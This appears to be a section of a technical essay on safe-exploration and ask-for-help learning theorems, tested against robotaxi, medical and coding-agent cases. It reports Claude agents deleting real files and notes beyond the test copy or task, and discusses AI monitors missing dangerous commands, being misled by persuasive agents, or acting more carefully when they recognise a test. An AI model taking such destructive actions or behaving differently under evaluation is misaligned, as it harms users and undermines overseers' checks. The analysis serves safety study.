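Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes two later cases. In one, from September 2026, a user told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. A Windows feature that links one folder to another led it outside the copy, and it deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds. At more than 450 files a second, nobody could have stepped in before most of the damage was done. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, also reported the incident.

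On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and Claude deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

We can't use news stories to estimate how often agents destroy data, because few people report a deletion they reversed in a minute. Judging from these cases, a practical test of whether deletion is reversible is whether a recent copy exists that the agent has no permission to delete. Companies can arrange this cheaply. Where they have, trial and error with files and databases is reasonable, and the stronger assumptions matter mainly for payments, messages and leaks.

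### Collisions and treatments

A self-driving car can also correct most of its actions. If it drifts 20 centimetres toward the edge of its lane, it can steer back a moment later. But at 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so it may have less than a second to reverse a decision to keep going. Unlike a damaged bumper, a death or severe brain injury from a crash cannot be repaired.

Engineers can leave more room to correct mistakes here too, but the drawbacks are greater than in software. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter but doubles the travel time. Simulators make trial and error safe during training because a simulated car can crash and start again. However, they help only with situations they reproduce accurately, and the car still has to drive on real roads.

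Medical treatments vary in how easily they can be reversed. A doctor can stop most drugs, but their effects don't stop at once. If the body clears half of a drug each day, an eighth remains after three days. A surgeon can't undo the removal of a healthy organ. Some treatments are dangerous to withdraw. Patients who have taken steroid tablets for months can become seriously ill if they stop suddenly, because their bodies have cut back their own production of a vital hormone.

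A wrong diagnostic report is easy to correct, but the error can be hard to notice. When an agent deletes a live database, customers start seeing errors within minutes. But when a diagnostic system marks a scan with an early tumour as clear, there may be no reason to look again until symptoms appear, and by then the tumour may be untreatable. Hospitals can catch some of these errors by having a second reader check the scans, though this uses up the time the system was supposed to save.

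So in both robotics and medicine, a learner can make errors that no recovery tool can fix, and it needs some other protection. If it can't get an answer from a mentor, the natural protection is to do nothing.

### A guarantee for learners that can abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a guarantee for a learner without a mentor. The learner starts with a task policy from earlier training. At each step it either commits, which means following the task policy, or abstains. Abstaining always earns zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, because a single action can do enormous harm and rarely does enormous good.

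As in the ask-for-help theorems, states are points in a space of n dimensions. The origin stands for a fully familiar situation, and a state's distance from the origin measures how far out-of-distribution it is. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Committing at the origin earns a positive reward, so the task policy is useful somewhere.
- The reward for committing is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance between two states. It can't suddenly plunge from one state to a very similar one.
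- States are independent and identically distributed. Each one is a fresh draw from the same fixed distribution, whatever the learner did before.
- The learner knows L, the level of noise in its rewards, and the horizon T. It can also measure every state's distance from the origin.

A learner that abstains doesn't find out what committing would have earned, so it can't learn by waiting. It has to take some risks to discover where its policy works.

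Liaw and Plaut first show why a learner must choose carefully when to risk committing. Suppose committing earns 1 minus L times the state's distance from the origin, and states are so widely spread that their average distance is infinite. Any algorithm that always commits on the first step then has infinite expected regret. They also show that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every state lies at distance T. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always earn 1 − LT, and the learner can't find out which without committing. If it never commits, it loses T points in the first case, but if it commits even once, it loses about LT points in the second.

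Between these extremes, the following algorithm works:

1. Before the run, the learner marks out a ball around the origin with a radius of ln T, and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If a state falls outside the ball, the learner abstains.
3. If it falls inside, the learner looks up its average reward from earlier commits in the same cube. It adds a margin for noise and for variation within the cube, and abstains if the total is still below zero.
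4. Otherwise it commits, observes the reward and updates the average.

The region of safe exploration is a ball that starts larger when the planned run is longer. It doesn't expand during a run, even if every commit near its edge goes well. Liaw and Plaut suggest such expansion as a future improvement.

The logarithm keeps mistakes affordable. If L is 1, a single commit inside the ball loses at most about 9 points in a run of 10,000 steps, and about 18 in a run of 100 million. At the same time, the ball eventually covers almost all of any fixed distribution, so the learner abstains on a shrinking share of steps. The final bound, without constants, is

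regret: (L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · p(ln T)

where v measures the noise and p(ln T) is the probability that a state falls outside the ball. Both terms are sublinear. The second can shrink very slowly, however. If p(R) falls as 1/R, the learner abstains for this reason on about 7% of steps in a run of a million, and still on 3.6% in a run of a trillion.

The first term is large as well. A learner that never does anything has regret of at most T after T steps, since it misses at most one point per step. With L + v equal to 1 and no states outside the ball, the bound falls below T only after about 24 million steps in one dimension and about 10^20 in two. These are worst-case figures without constants, but they show that the theorem can't yet be used to certify a product, even though it establishes a principle.

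"Safe exploration" also has a limited meaning here, because the theorem limits total loss, which is a weaker guarantee than avoiding catastrophe. The learner deliberately commits in cubes that may be bad until it has enough evidence to stop. Because every loss is a finite number of points, a long enough run can make up for any of them, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every horizon. With L equal to 1, a loss of 15 points is impossible inside the ball in a run of 10,000 steps, but possible in a run of 100 million. If those 15 points stand for a death, the algorithm permits more dangerous experiments simply because the operator plans to run it for longer.

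### What it costs to wait

The proof would still work if every abstention had the same known cost, such as a fee for towing the car, instead of zero reward, because adding that amount to the rewards of both options leaves regret unchanged. But the fallback must never be disastrous. If it could be, both options would be risky in the unfamiliar states where the learner relies on the fallback, and the Heaven or Hell problem would return.

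Coding agents come closest to meeting this requirement. If an agent stops, the files stay as they are, and the developer usually loses some time. If the PocketOS agent had stopped instead of deleting anything, it would have left an unfinished task on a test system. Researchers have also tried telling agents that they may quit. But stopping can do harm when an agent is halfway through moving a live database or is defending a network during an attack. Coding agents fit the independence assumption less well, because the steps of one task resemble each other. An agent in an unfamiliar codebase may find every state far from the origin and abstain throughout, which is safe but gets no work done.

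Whether a robot can stop safely depends on the machine. A factory arm can usually freeze in place, but a drone that cuts its motors falls. A car can stop safely in a parking bay, but not in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, stopped robotaxis blocked roads. Pulling over is also a driving manoeuvre, which the car has to carry out in the same conditions that made its system uncertain. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Because it had misjudged the situation, it then tried to pull over as a fallback while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and adding to her injuries.

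The effects of a stop also carry over to later steps. In the theorem, a learner that abstains gets a fresh state next time, but a car that stops in a live lane is still there a second later, with traffic approaching from behind. A fallback for a car therefore has to be a whole policy, covering where to stop, how to get there and what to do next. Plaut allows for this by describing abstention more generally as following a fallback policy that people already know to be safe. Much of the difficulty then lies in establishing that the fallback is safe, since someone has to test it in the strange conditions where the car will use it.

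In medicine, the patient's condition may keep changing while the system waits. For a routine screening scan, abstaining means sending the image to a radiologist, and a day's delay usually does little harm. When an automated insulin pump loses the signal from the glucose sensor, it typically returns to a preset background dose rather than stopping, because a patient with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after some hours without insulin.

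Stroke treatment has no such default. If a clot is blocking an artery in the brain, a clot-dissolving drug can prevent lasting disability, but doctors normally have to give it within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms. If the cause is bleeding, the same drug can kill. The symptoms can look the same in both cases, so a system that knew only the symptoms would have no safe action, and a patient with a clot would lose more brain tissue every minute it waited. Doctors use a brain scan to check for bleeding. The learner in the theorem has no equivalent of the scan, because it can only commit or abstain, and abstaining gives it no information.

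## Does the mentor know the safe action?

When neither acting nor waiting is safe, a learner has to ask a mentor who knows what to do. Most of the ask-for-help theorems guarantee only that the learner will do almost as well as the mentor. If the mentor would have given a patient a fatal dose, a learner that gives the same dose has no regret relative to the mentor.

### Safety relative to the mentor

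Suppose a mentor makes a fatal error once in every 100,000 decisions. The chance of getting through a million decisions without one is about e^(−10), or one in 22,000. If the error rate is one in 100 million, the chance is about 99%.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in *Avoiding Catastrophe* that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to fail eventually, since the learner can then match the mentor by failing too. They add that their bounds still limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. Even the first of these two mentors has a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions.

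For a 99% chance of surviving T decisions, the mentor's rate of fatal errors has to be below about 0.01/T. That rate is averaged over all decisions, most of which are harmless. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerous, a mentor who makes one fatal error per 100 million decisions gets one in 100,000 dangerous decisions wrong.

It is very hard to check that a person is this reliable. After n decisions without a fatal error, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of fatal errors is below about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million decisions without one. Someone who made a decision every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 400 years to make that many, so the evidence has to come from the pooled records of many people.

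Driving has such records. About 1.2 people die per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company's robotaxis drive over four million miles a week. A fleet that size with the average human record would be involved in two or three deaths a year, and its regret relative to human drivers would be zero. A learner can also do better than people. By Waymo's own count, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues can't guarantee such an improvement, because they limit only how much worse than the mentor the learner can be. Kosoy's theorem can guarantee one because it compares the learner with the best possible policy.

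Two of the Bayesian guarantees depend on the mentor in a similar way. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee against a new kind of disaster holds only until the mentor causes a disaster of that kind, and the imitation theorem of Cohen and colleagues does not protect against events that were already likely with the demonstrator in charge.

It also matters whether the mentor's errors are random slips or false beliefs. Suppose a mentor answers wrongly at random 1% of the time, and the same situation comes up 1,000 times. Acting alone, the mentor would make about ten errors and almost certainly at least one. A learner that asks once and copies the answer every time has a 99% chance of making no errors and a 1% chance of making 1,000. Both average ten errors, but if a single error is fatal, the learner is far safer than its mentor. The learner loses this advantage if the mentor has a false belief. A mentor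 who believes a dangerous drug is safe will give the same wrong answer every time, so asking more often won't help.

### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy requires that the mentor never enter a trap and that it take an optimal action with probability greater than some small number ε.

The condition about optimal actions is lenient. If ε drops from 1% to 0.01% and there are only a few possible actions, the bound on regret grows about threefold and the bound on delegations about 32-fold. The condition about traps, however, allows no exceptions, and people make mistakes. Kosoy's learner delegates only when some plausible hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the proposed action, so if every hypothesis gives the advisor a one-in-a-billion chance of taking any given action by mistake, the learner never delegates. A softer condition could allow the advisor a small chance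 of entering a trap, but the guarantee would have to include that chance.

The condition must also hold in states that the advisor would never reach alone. An advisor who takes the optimal action 1% of the time has a 10^(−20) probability of completing ten steps of an optimal plan, but the learner may well complete all ten. It can then ask for help in a state no human has ever been in, and the theorem assumes that the advisor can still avoid every trap there.

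The assumption that a mentor knows the safe action is most open to attack for decisions that people don't understand, because there may be no such mentor. If a learner halfway through building a nuclear reactor asks someone who knows nothing about reactors which valve to open, that person's excellent everyday judgement won't help. Cohen and Hutter describe a related weakness in systems where a mentor watches and steps in. The mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is too complex for the mentor to carry out by accident. For example, an accountant who could never devise a 40-step fraud might still approve each of its steps.

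One answer to the objection is to keep the learner in situations the mentor knows. *Safe Learning*, by Plaut and colleagues, has the learner imitate the mentor. When the paper's bound is tight, the learner reaches almost the same states as the mentor would, with almost the same probabilities. If the mentor would never start building a reactor, the learner will rarely need to ask about one. But the learner also can't do much that the mentor couldn't.

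More ambitiously, the mentor and the learner could record their reasons for each step in a shared diary. A sensible mentor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of it, so a learner that copies this behaviour would write the explanation before building anything. This works only if the explanation is accurate and the mentor can understand it.

A weaker requirement is that the learner do as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs about the world. Building such a learner is a good decision from the advisor's point of view, but any false beliefs the advisor holds will still cause harm.

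### A wrong answer about a school bus

Reactors are an extreme case. Most questions in the three domains are about things people understand well, but a mentor can still get them wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account of one such error in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east in Austin, Texas. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required approaching drivers to stop. The weather was clear and the sun was up.

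The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

In the theorem's terms, the Waymo did what a learner should do by asking for help when it was unsure and then acting on the answer. If we treat the assistant as the mentor, the car's regret on that step was zero. But the car was already right to wait, and asking for help made the outcome worse.

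The theorem's mentor sees the full state and names an action, whereas the assistant in this exchange answered a question of fact and left the car to decide what to do. Other local drivers might not have been better mentors, since humans were driving the other five vehicles that passed the bus.

Bad advice was only one cause of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 violations before the company recalled its software in December 2025. Waymo said a software fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding, so the assistant was acting as a check on a known weakness in the software.

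The problem continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another incident on 25 March. In November 2026 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the recall had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported updating every affected car. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

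Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their assistants. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. No other company had a similar policy. This policy probably doesn't explain the January error, because that assistant was in Michigan. Waymo also checks assistants' driving records, colour vision and spatial recognition, and tests them for drugs. These requirements are sensible, but outsiders still don't know how often an assistant gives a wrong answer. All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate the mentor's reliability.

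Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that the school bus case casts doubt on this. The claim is believable when the car has its own evidence against the advice. If an assistant suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it, the car can wait. But the car in Austin requested help because its own reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A car can filter out the errors it can recognize, but these are mostly in answers to questions it didn't need to ask.

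A company could instead require more evidence for the riskier answer. The car might stay put after one "Yes" but move only after two assistants say "No". If each wrongly says "No" once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both will do so once in a million times. The improvement would be smaller if both watch the same unclear video, because their errors would not be fully independent.

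### When experts disagree

The assistant's answer was plainly wrong because the lights were flashing, but in medicine it can be hard to say which expert is wrong. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists each read slides from 60 of 240 breast biopsies, then compared their answers with the consensus of three experts.

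| Consensus diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Benign, without abnormal cells | 87% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% |
| All cases | 75% |

The three experts had also disagreed among themselves. When they first read the slides independently, they were unanimous on only 75% of the cases.

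These figures overstate the errors in everyday practice because the test contained far more borderline cases than a pathologist normally sees, and participants had only one slide per case and couldn't consult a colleague. But the theorems also assume a mentor who answers alone and immediately. A learner that perfectly copied a typical participant would have diagnosed about 4% of the invasive cancers in this test as something less serious. Even if two hospitals each trained a learner with no regret relative to its own pathologist, the learners could give the same patient different diagnoses.

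A mentor's average accuracy may also differ from its accuracy on the cases the learner asks about. A learner is supposed to handle familiar cases alone and ask about the rest. If the cases that confuse the learner also divide experts, the mentor will be less reliable on queries than on ordinary cases. For example, if a learner had asked only about atypia, its mentor would have agreed with the consensus 48% of the time. But a case can be new to the learner and still easy for an expert, such as a common disease on a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

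A second opinion on every case cut the share of wrong diagnoses from 24.7% to 18.1% in a later simulation with the same data, *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation of breast histopathology* (Elmore et al., 2016). For a safety guarantee, a panel is therefore a better mentor than one doctor, though it takes more staff time and still gets many borderline cases wrong.

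### Mentors who get out of practice

The theorems assume that the mentor's skill doesn't decline over time. But the algorithm is designed to ask the mentor for help less and less often, and people who get less practice may become worse at the task.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The date of the examination then determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more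 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate before AI was introduced. A different mix of patients could explain part of the drop in both groups. The study also covers only three months, and most adenomas never become cancer. The fall is still worrying because doctors were doing almost half of the examinations without AI, so they were getting regular practice.

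A mentor can lose some skill without making the system less safe overall. If the share of a mentor's answers that are fatal triples while the number of queries falls tenfold, fatal answers still fall by 70%. The danger is greater when the system fails altogether and a mentor who is out of practice has to make every decision. Regular practice on realistic cases is the obvious remedy, and Waymo already retrains its remote assistants every six months.

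### Half a million lines in eleven days

A developer who supervises a coding agent may have the necessary skill and still not know what the agent has done. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised Claude as it moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days.

The 535,000 lines of code over 11 days average nearly 49,000 lines a day. A careful reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need about 1,340 hours, or 167 eight-hour days, to read them all. No one could have read that much code closely in 11 days, so supervision at this scale has to mean something other than closely reading all the code.

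Checking a port from Zig to Rust can mean running the old and new programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. The old program does part of the mentor's job, since it shows the right behaviour for any input that someone tries. Rust's compiler does another part, because it rejects many memory errors that Zig's compiler allows, except in code the programmer marks as unsafe. The human decides which tests to run and investigates the failures.

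This approach is much weaker for new software, because there is no old program to compare it with. Tests can also miss problems their designers didn't think of. A payment system could pass ten thousand tests and still contain a command that deletes the customer records once a year, if none of the tests simulates that date.

The mentor in the theorems says what they would do, but the engineer reviews someone else's work and says whether it is acceptable. Reviewing is often easier, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. It can also be harder, because the engineer has to notice one bad line among thousands that look fine, and so has the same problem as the accountant.

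The most practical response is probably to save human judgement for actions that nobody can undo. Developers can usually repair errors in ported code if they catch them before release. If only 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a developer who reviews just those would review one action in 125. But the agent's tools would have to identify irreversible actions reliably, and the deletion of PocketOS's live database shows how difficult that can be.

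### An AI as mentor

An AI mentor could read everything the agent writes. The mathematics doesn't require a human mentor, and Cohen and Hutter explicitly allow the mentor to be a "known-safe policy". An AI model also fits some of the assumptions better than a person does. It doesn't tire, and if its operators fix its settings and never update it, its behaviour stays the same throughout. The difficulty is knowing that the model is safe.

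Testers could estimate how often the mentor misses dangerous commands by hiding some among ordinary ones. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 varied dangerous cases without a single miss. An AI mentor could review that many, but a human could not. People could be tested the same way on a smaller scale. If Waymo's assistants correctly judged 3,000 clips of buses with flashing lights, the company could be fairly sure that they miss fewer than one in 1,000, provided the clips resembled what they see at work.

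A mentor that catches most planted errors may still miss the learner's own errors if the two share blind spots. Suppose a coding agent proposes a disastrous command once in 1,000 tasks, and the mentor misses 1% of disastrous commands in general. If their errors are independent, one task in 100,000 ends in disaster. But if the mentor has the same training as the agent and makes the same misjudgement half the time, the rate is one in 2,000. Testers should therefore measure the mentor on errors the agent has actually made, as well as on planted ones. Using a model from another company as the mentor may reduce the overlap, but much of its training data is likely to be similar.

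The tests also have to include deliberate attempts to mislead the mentor. An agent may argue persuasively for a bad command, or pass on a web page that contains misleading instructions. An AI mentor might recognize a test and behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Once its developer releases a new version, the old results no longer establish how reliable it is.

Someone still has to know the right answers to the test questions. This is easy for cases like a deleted database or a stopped school bus. For a borderline biopsy, testers may have to follow patients for years to find out who was right. For a decision that no human understands, the outcome may be their only evidence, and if the outcome is a catastrophe, that evidence comes too late to prevent it.

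## Can the mentor answer often enough and in time?

In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor always answers before the learner acts, however often the learner asks. But real mentors work in shifts, need time to understand a question, and can deal with only one at a time.

### How often the algorithm asks

At each step, the algorithm in *Safe Learning* makes a random query with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps in the run and n is the number of state dimensions. This rate is a minimum because the algorithm also makes out-of-distribution queries.

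The table gives the rate for several values of n and the bound on how much the learner adds to the mentor's risk of catastrophe. Like the earlier one-dimensional example, it sets L, d and σ to 1 and leaves out constants.

| Dimensions (n) | Random query rate in a run of a million steps | Run length at which the rate is 1% | Bound on added risk over a million steps | Run length at which the bound falls below 1 |
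|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 | 0.36 | about 2,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 | 1.25 | about 9 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 | 7.6 | about 5 × 10^43 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 | 13.8 | about 10^640 |

Each extra dimension multiplies the run length needed for a 1% rate by 10,000. A billion cars making a thousand decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10^29 decisions.

In ten dimensions, a learner with a million steps asks the mentor on more than half of them and still has no guarantee, because the bound on its risk is above 1. The threshold ε for treating a state as familiar is 0.28, which is very loose. The learner can make up to 27 mistakes, and each can add 28 percentage points to the risk.

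An operator could choose a lower rate of random queries, but this reduces the total number of queries only so far. With fewer random queries the learner makes more mistakes, so the operator has to reduce ε to keep the total risk steady. A smaller ε means more out-of-distribution queries, up to about 1/εⁿ for each action. The two kinds of query are about equally frequent when the random-query rate is about T^(−1/(n+1)), which is the square of the rate in the table. For a million steps, that rate is still 28% in ten dimensions and 87% in a hundred. At that setting, the bound on added risk no longer shrinks as runs get longer.

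Many of these queries could wait, however, because the answer to a random query in a familiar state affects only the learner's later choices. A company could log them and have someone answer them overnight, though the learner would make some extra mistakes in the meantime because its policy weights would be out of date. In one dimension, about 31,600 of the 34,000 queries in a run of a million steps are random, which leaves about 2,400 that need an immediate answer. In ten dimensions this helps less, because the bound allows about 285,000 urgent queries for each action.

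### Starting with data, or with fewer dimensions

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They respond that the learner starts with no data and learns only from queries. They expect that data collected before the run would remove the need to cover the whole space with queries and could significantly improve the bounds. They haven't yet proved such a bound.

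The reply is reasonable, because no company puts an untrained car on the road. Recorded human decisions can serve as precedents, and using them doesn't require a mentor to respond in time. But prior data doesn't change the number of precedents needed to cover a space, which is on the order of ten billion for ten dimensions at a distance of 0.1. Recordings on that scale exist, since a hundred million miles of driving at 20 mph comes to 18 billion seconds, but most of those seconds are near-copies. They will cover ordinary traffic densely but include almost nothing like a citywide power cut. Prior data should therefore greatly reduce the total number of queries, but the learner would still have to ask about rare events, when a mentor may be busiest.

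The learner may also need fewer queries if the states it meets have low effective dimension. A camera image has millions of pixels, but the images a car's camera records vary in far fewer ways. The limit on out-of-distribution queries depends on how many of the states the learner meets can all be more than ε apart from each other. If those states lie on a surface with m dimensions, this number grows as 1/ε^m, even if the state description has n dimensions. An operator who knew m could then use it in place of n when choosing the query rate and the threshold.

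This would help a lot with a state of a hundred dimensions, but m would have to be tiny. To get the random query rate down to 1%, a run of a trillion steps needs an effective dimension of at most 2, and a run of a million steps can't reach 1% even in one dimension. A car that only has to stay in its lane on an empty road already has three dimensions: its distance from the centre line, its angle and its speed. In a run of a million steps, the algorithm would ask on 18% of them. Low dimension alone therefore can't make the algorithm practical, and a system that rarely asks must do so mostly because of prior training.

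### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides a week. If the assistants spent every second answering questions, they could give each ride at most 106 seconds on average. The real figure must be lower, because the 70 include the team that deals with collisions and emergency services.

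To compare this with the theorem, suppose that each answer takes 30 seconds, the cars average 20 mph and each second of driving is one step. The assistants could then answer on about one step in 500. In one dimension, the algorithm's random queries are that rare only if the run lasts at least 62 billion steps, which would take the whole fleet more than a year and a half. In two dimensions, it would take about 400,000 years. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a step. If a step were instead one decision every 30 seconds, the assistants could answer on about 6% of steps, and a week of driving would be long enough in two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the run would still need about 10^27 steps.

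Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this capacity the cars use, since the companies keep the frequency of requests secret.

Transmission delays are shorter than the time a person needs to think. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also collected figures from other companies, which ranged from 80 milliseconds, for messages from assistants to vehicles at the robotaxi developer Motional, to a worst case of 500 at the shuttle operator May Mobility. A car at 50 km/h travels seven metres in half a second. If the assistant then takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car travels another 70. Remote assistance can therefore help only with questions that can wait, such as how to get round a parked lorry.

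The companies accept this limit. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no assistant ever responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. If the trucks meet this requirement, their safety depends on the fallback, and the mentor mainly keeps them moving. The theorem about learners that can abstain would then fit Aurora better than the theorems about asking for help. Markey's office objects that this approach assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without guidance, which may be what the vehicle is unsure about.

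In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that the average request gets an answer in "a matter of seconds", but that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question by itself before the answer arrives. The theorem's algorithm, by contrast, always takes the mentor's action in an unfamiliar state. Proceeding alone may still be sensible, because a few seconds later the car may have a better view or the obstacle may have moved. But the proof doesn't cover that step, so the car's safety depends on its own judgement.

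The letters contain some evidence that demand for help falls with experience. Waymo wrote that software improvements had materially reduced its requests per mile, though it gave no figures. Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. If questions about everything else stayed constant, questions about obstacles fell by more than 99%. The theorems predict this kind of decline, but they describe a learner that updates itself as it goes, whereas Motional changed its software between releases.

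### The blackout of 20 December 2025

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. But the company had also programmed them to request confirmation from an assistant in some cases, a precaution from its early deployment.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. So many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service and told the cars to pull over so it could return them to its depots in waves.

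San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account, in which more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to go out and retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

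Waymo told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, the company apologized but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many assistants it had per operating car.

The theorem assumes that the world stands still while the agent waits for an answer, but in San Francisco traffic kept building up while the cars waited. The cars already had a suitable rule for dark signals and were waiting for someone to confirm it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". That is fair to the engineers, but a safety guarantee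 has to cover the cars and the call centre together.

Waymo addressed this by giving every car information about regional outages so that it can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. One message to the fleet then replaces thousands of separate questions. But nobody checks the car's judgement at an unusual junction, such as one where a police officer is waving traffic through against the usual rule.

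### When every car asks at once

A sublinear bound limits the total number of queries in a run, but not how many arrive in the same minute. This hardly matters for a single learner that takes one step at a time, but a fleet can send more queries at once than the mentor can answer in time, which can stop the system from working.

This hypothetical example uses Waymo's staffing figures, but the other numbers are invented. If 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each of the 3,000 cars asks once an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute and keeps about 25 assistants busy. When cars ask for unrelated reasons, the number of busy assistants varies with a standard deviation of about five. All 70 would be busy only if demand rose nine standard deviations above average, so a manager who looked only at ordinary days would think the service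 had far more staff than it needed.

Now suppose something unfamiliar happens everywhere at once, and each car asks for help every ten minutes. The assistants get 300 requests a minute at first, 160 more than they can answer, so a queue builds. It stops growing only because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask anything else. Eventually 1,400 cars are driving and 1,600 are stuck, and each stuck car waits more than 11 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give. The assistants would have kept up if each car had asked every 22 minutes.

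The weakness is the assumption that requests are independent. A shared cause makes thousands of cars uncertain at the same time, and such causes aren't especially rare. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the head of George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre said of the blackout, "This is not an edge case", since California often loses power.

In the example, the company would need 150 assistants to keep up with demand, more than twice its usual number, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also answer the most urgent requests first or take cars off the road. Waymo has since introduced a form of triage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will make fewer cars available if necessary.

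Waymo now does this on a larger scale. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there on 18 November 2026 after several cars caused jams on flooded streets. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that it stopped all service in the city at 4 a.m. the following Monday, ahead of further storms and with no date for a return. Withdrawing early keeps the number of questions within what the assistants can handle. It works well for a forecast storm, but it wouldn't have helped with a fire at a substation. Withdrawing also counts as regret if the mentor, a human driver, would have kept working through the rain.

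### Approval out of habit

Coding agents can usually wait for an answer without doing harm, so when human attention is short, the risk is a careless answer rather than a late one. The developer is present and answers within seconds, but may not have read the question.

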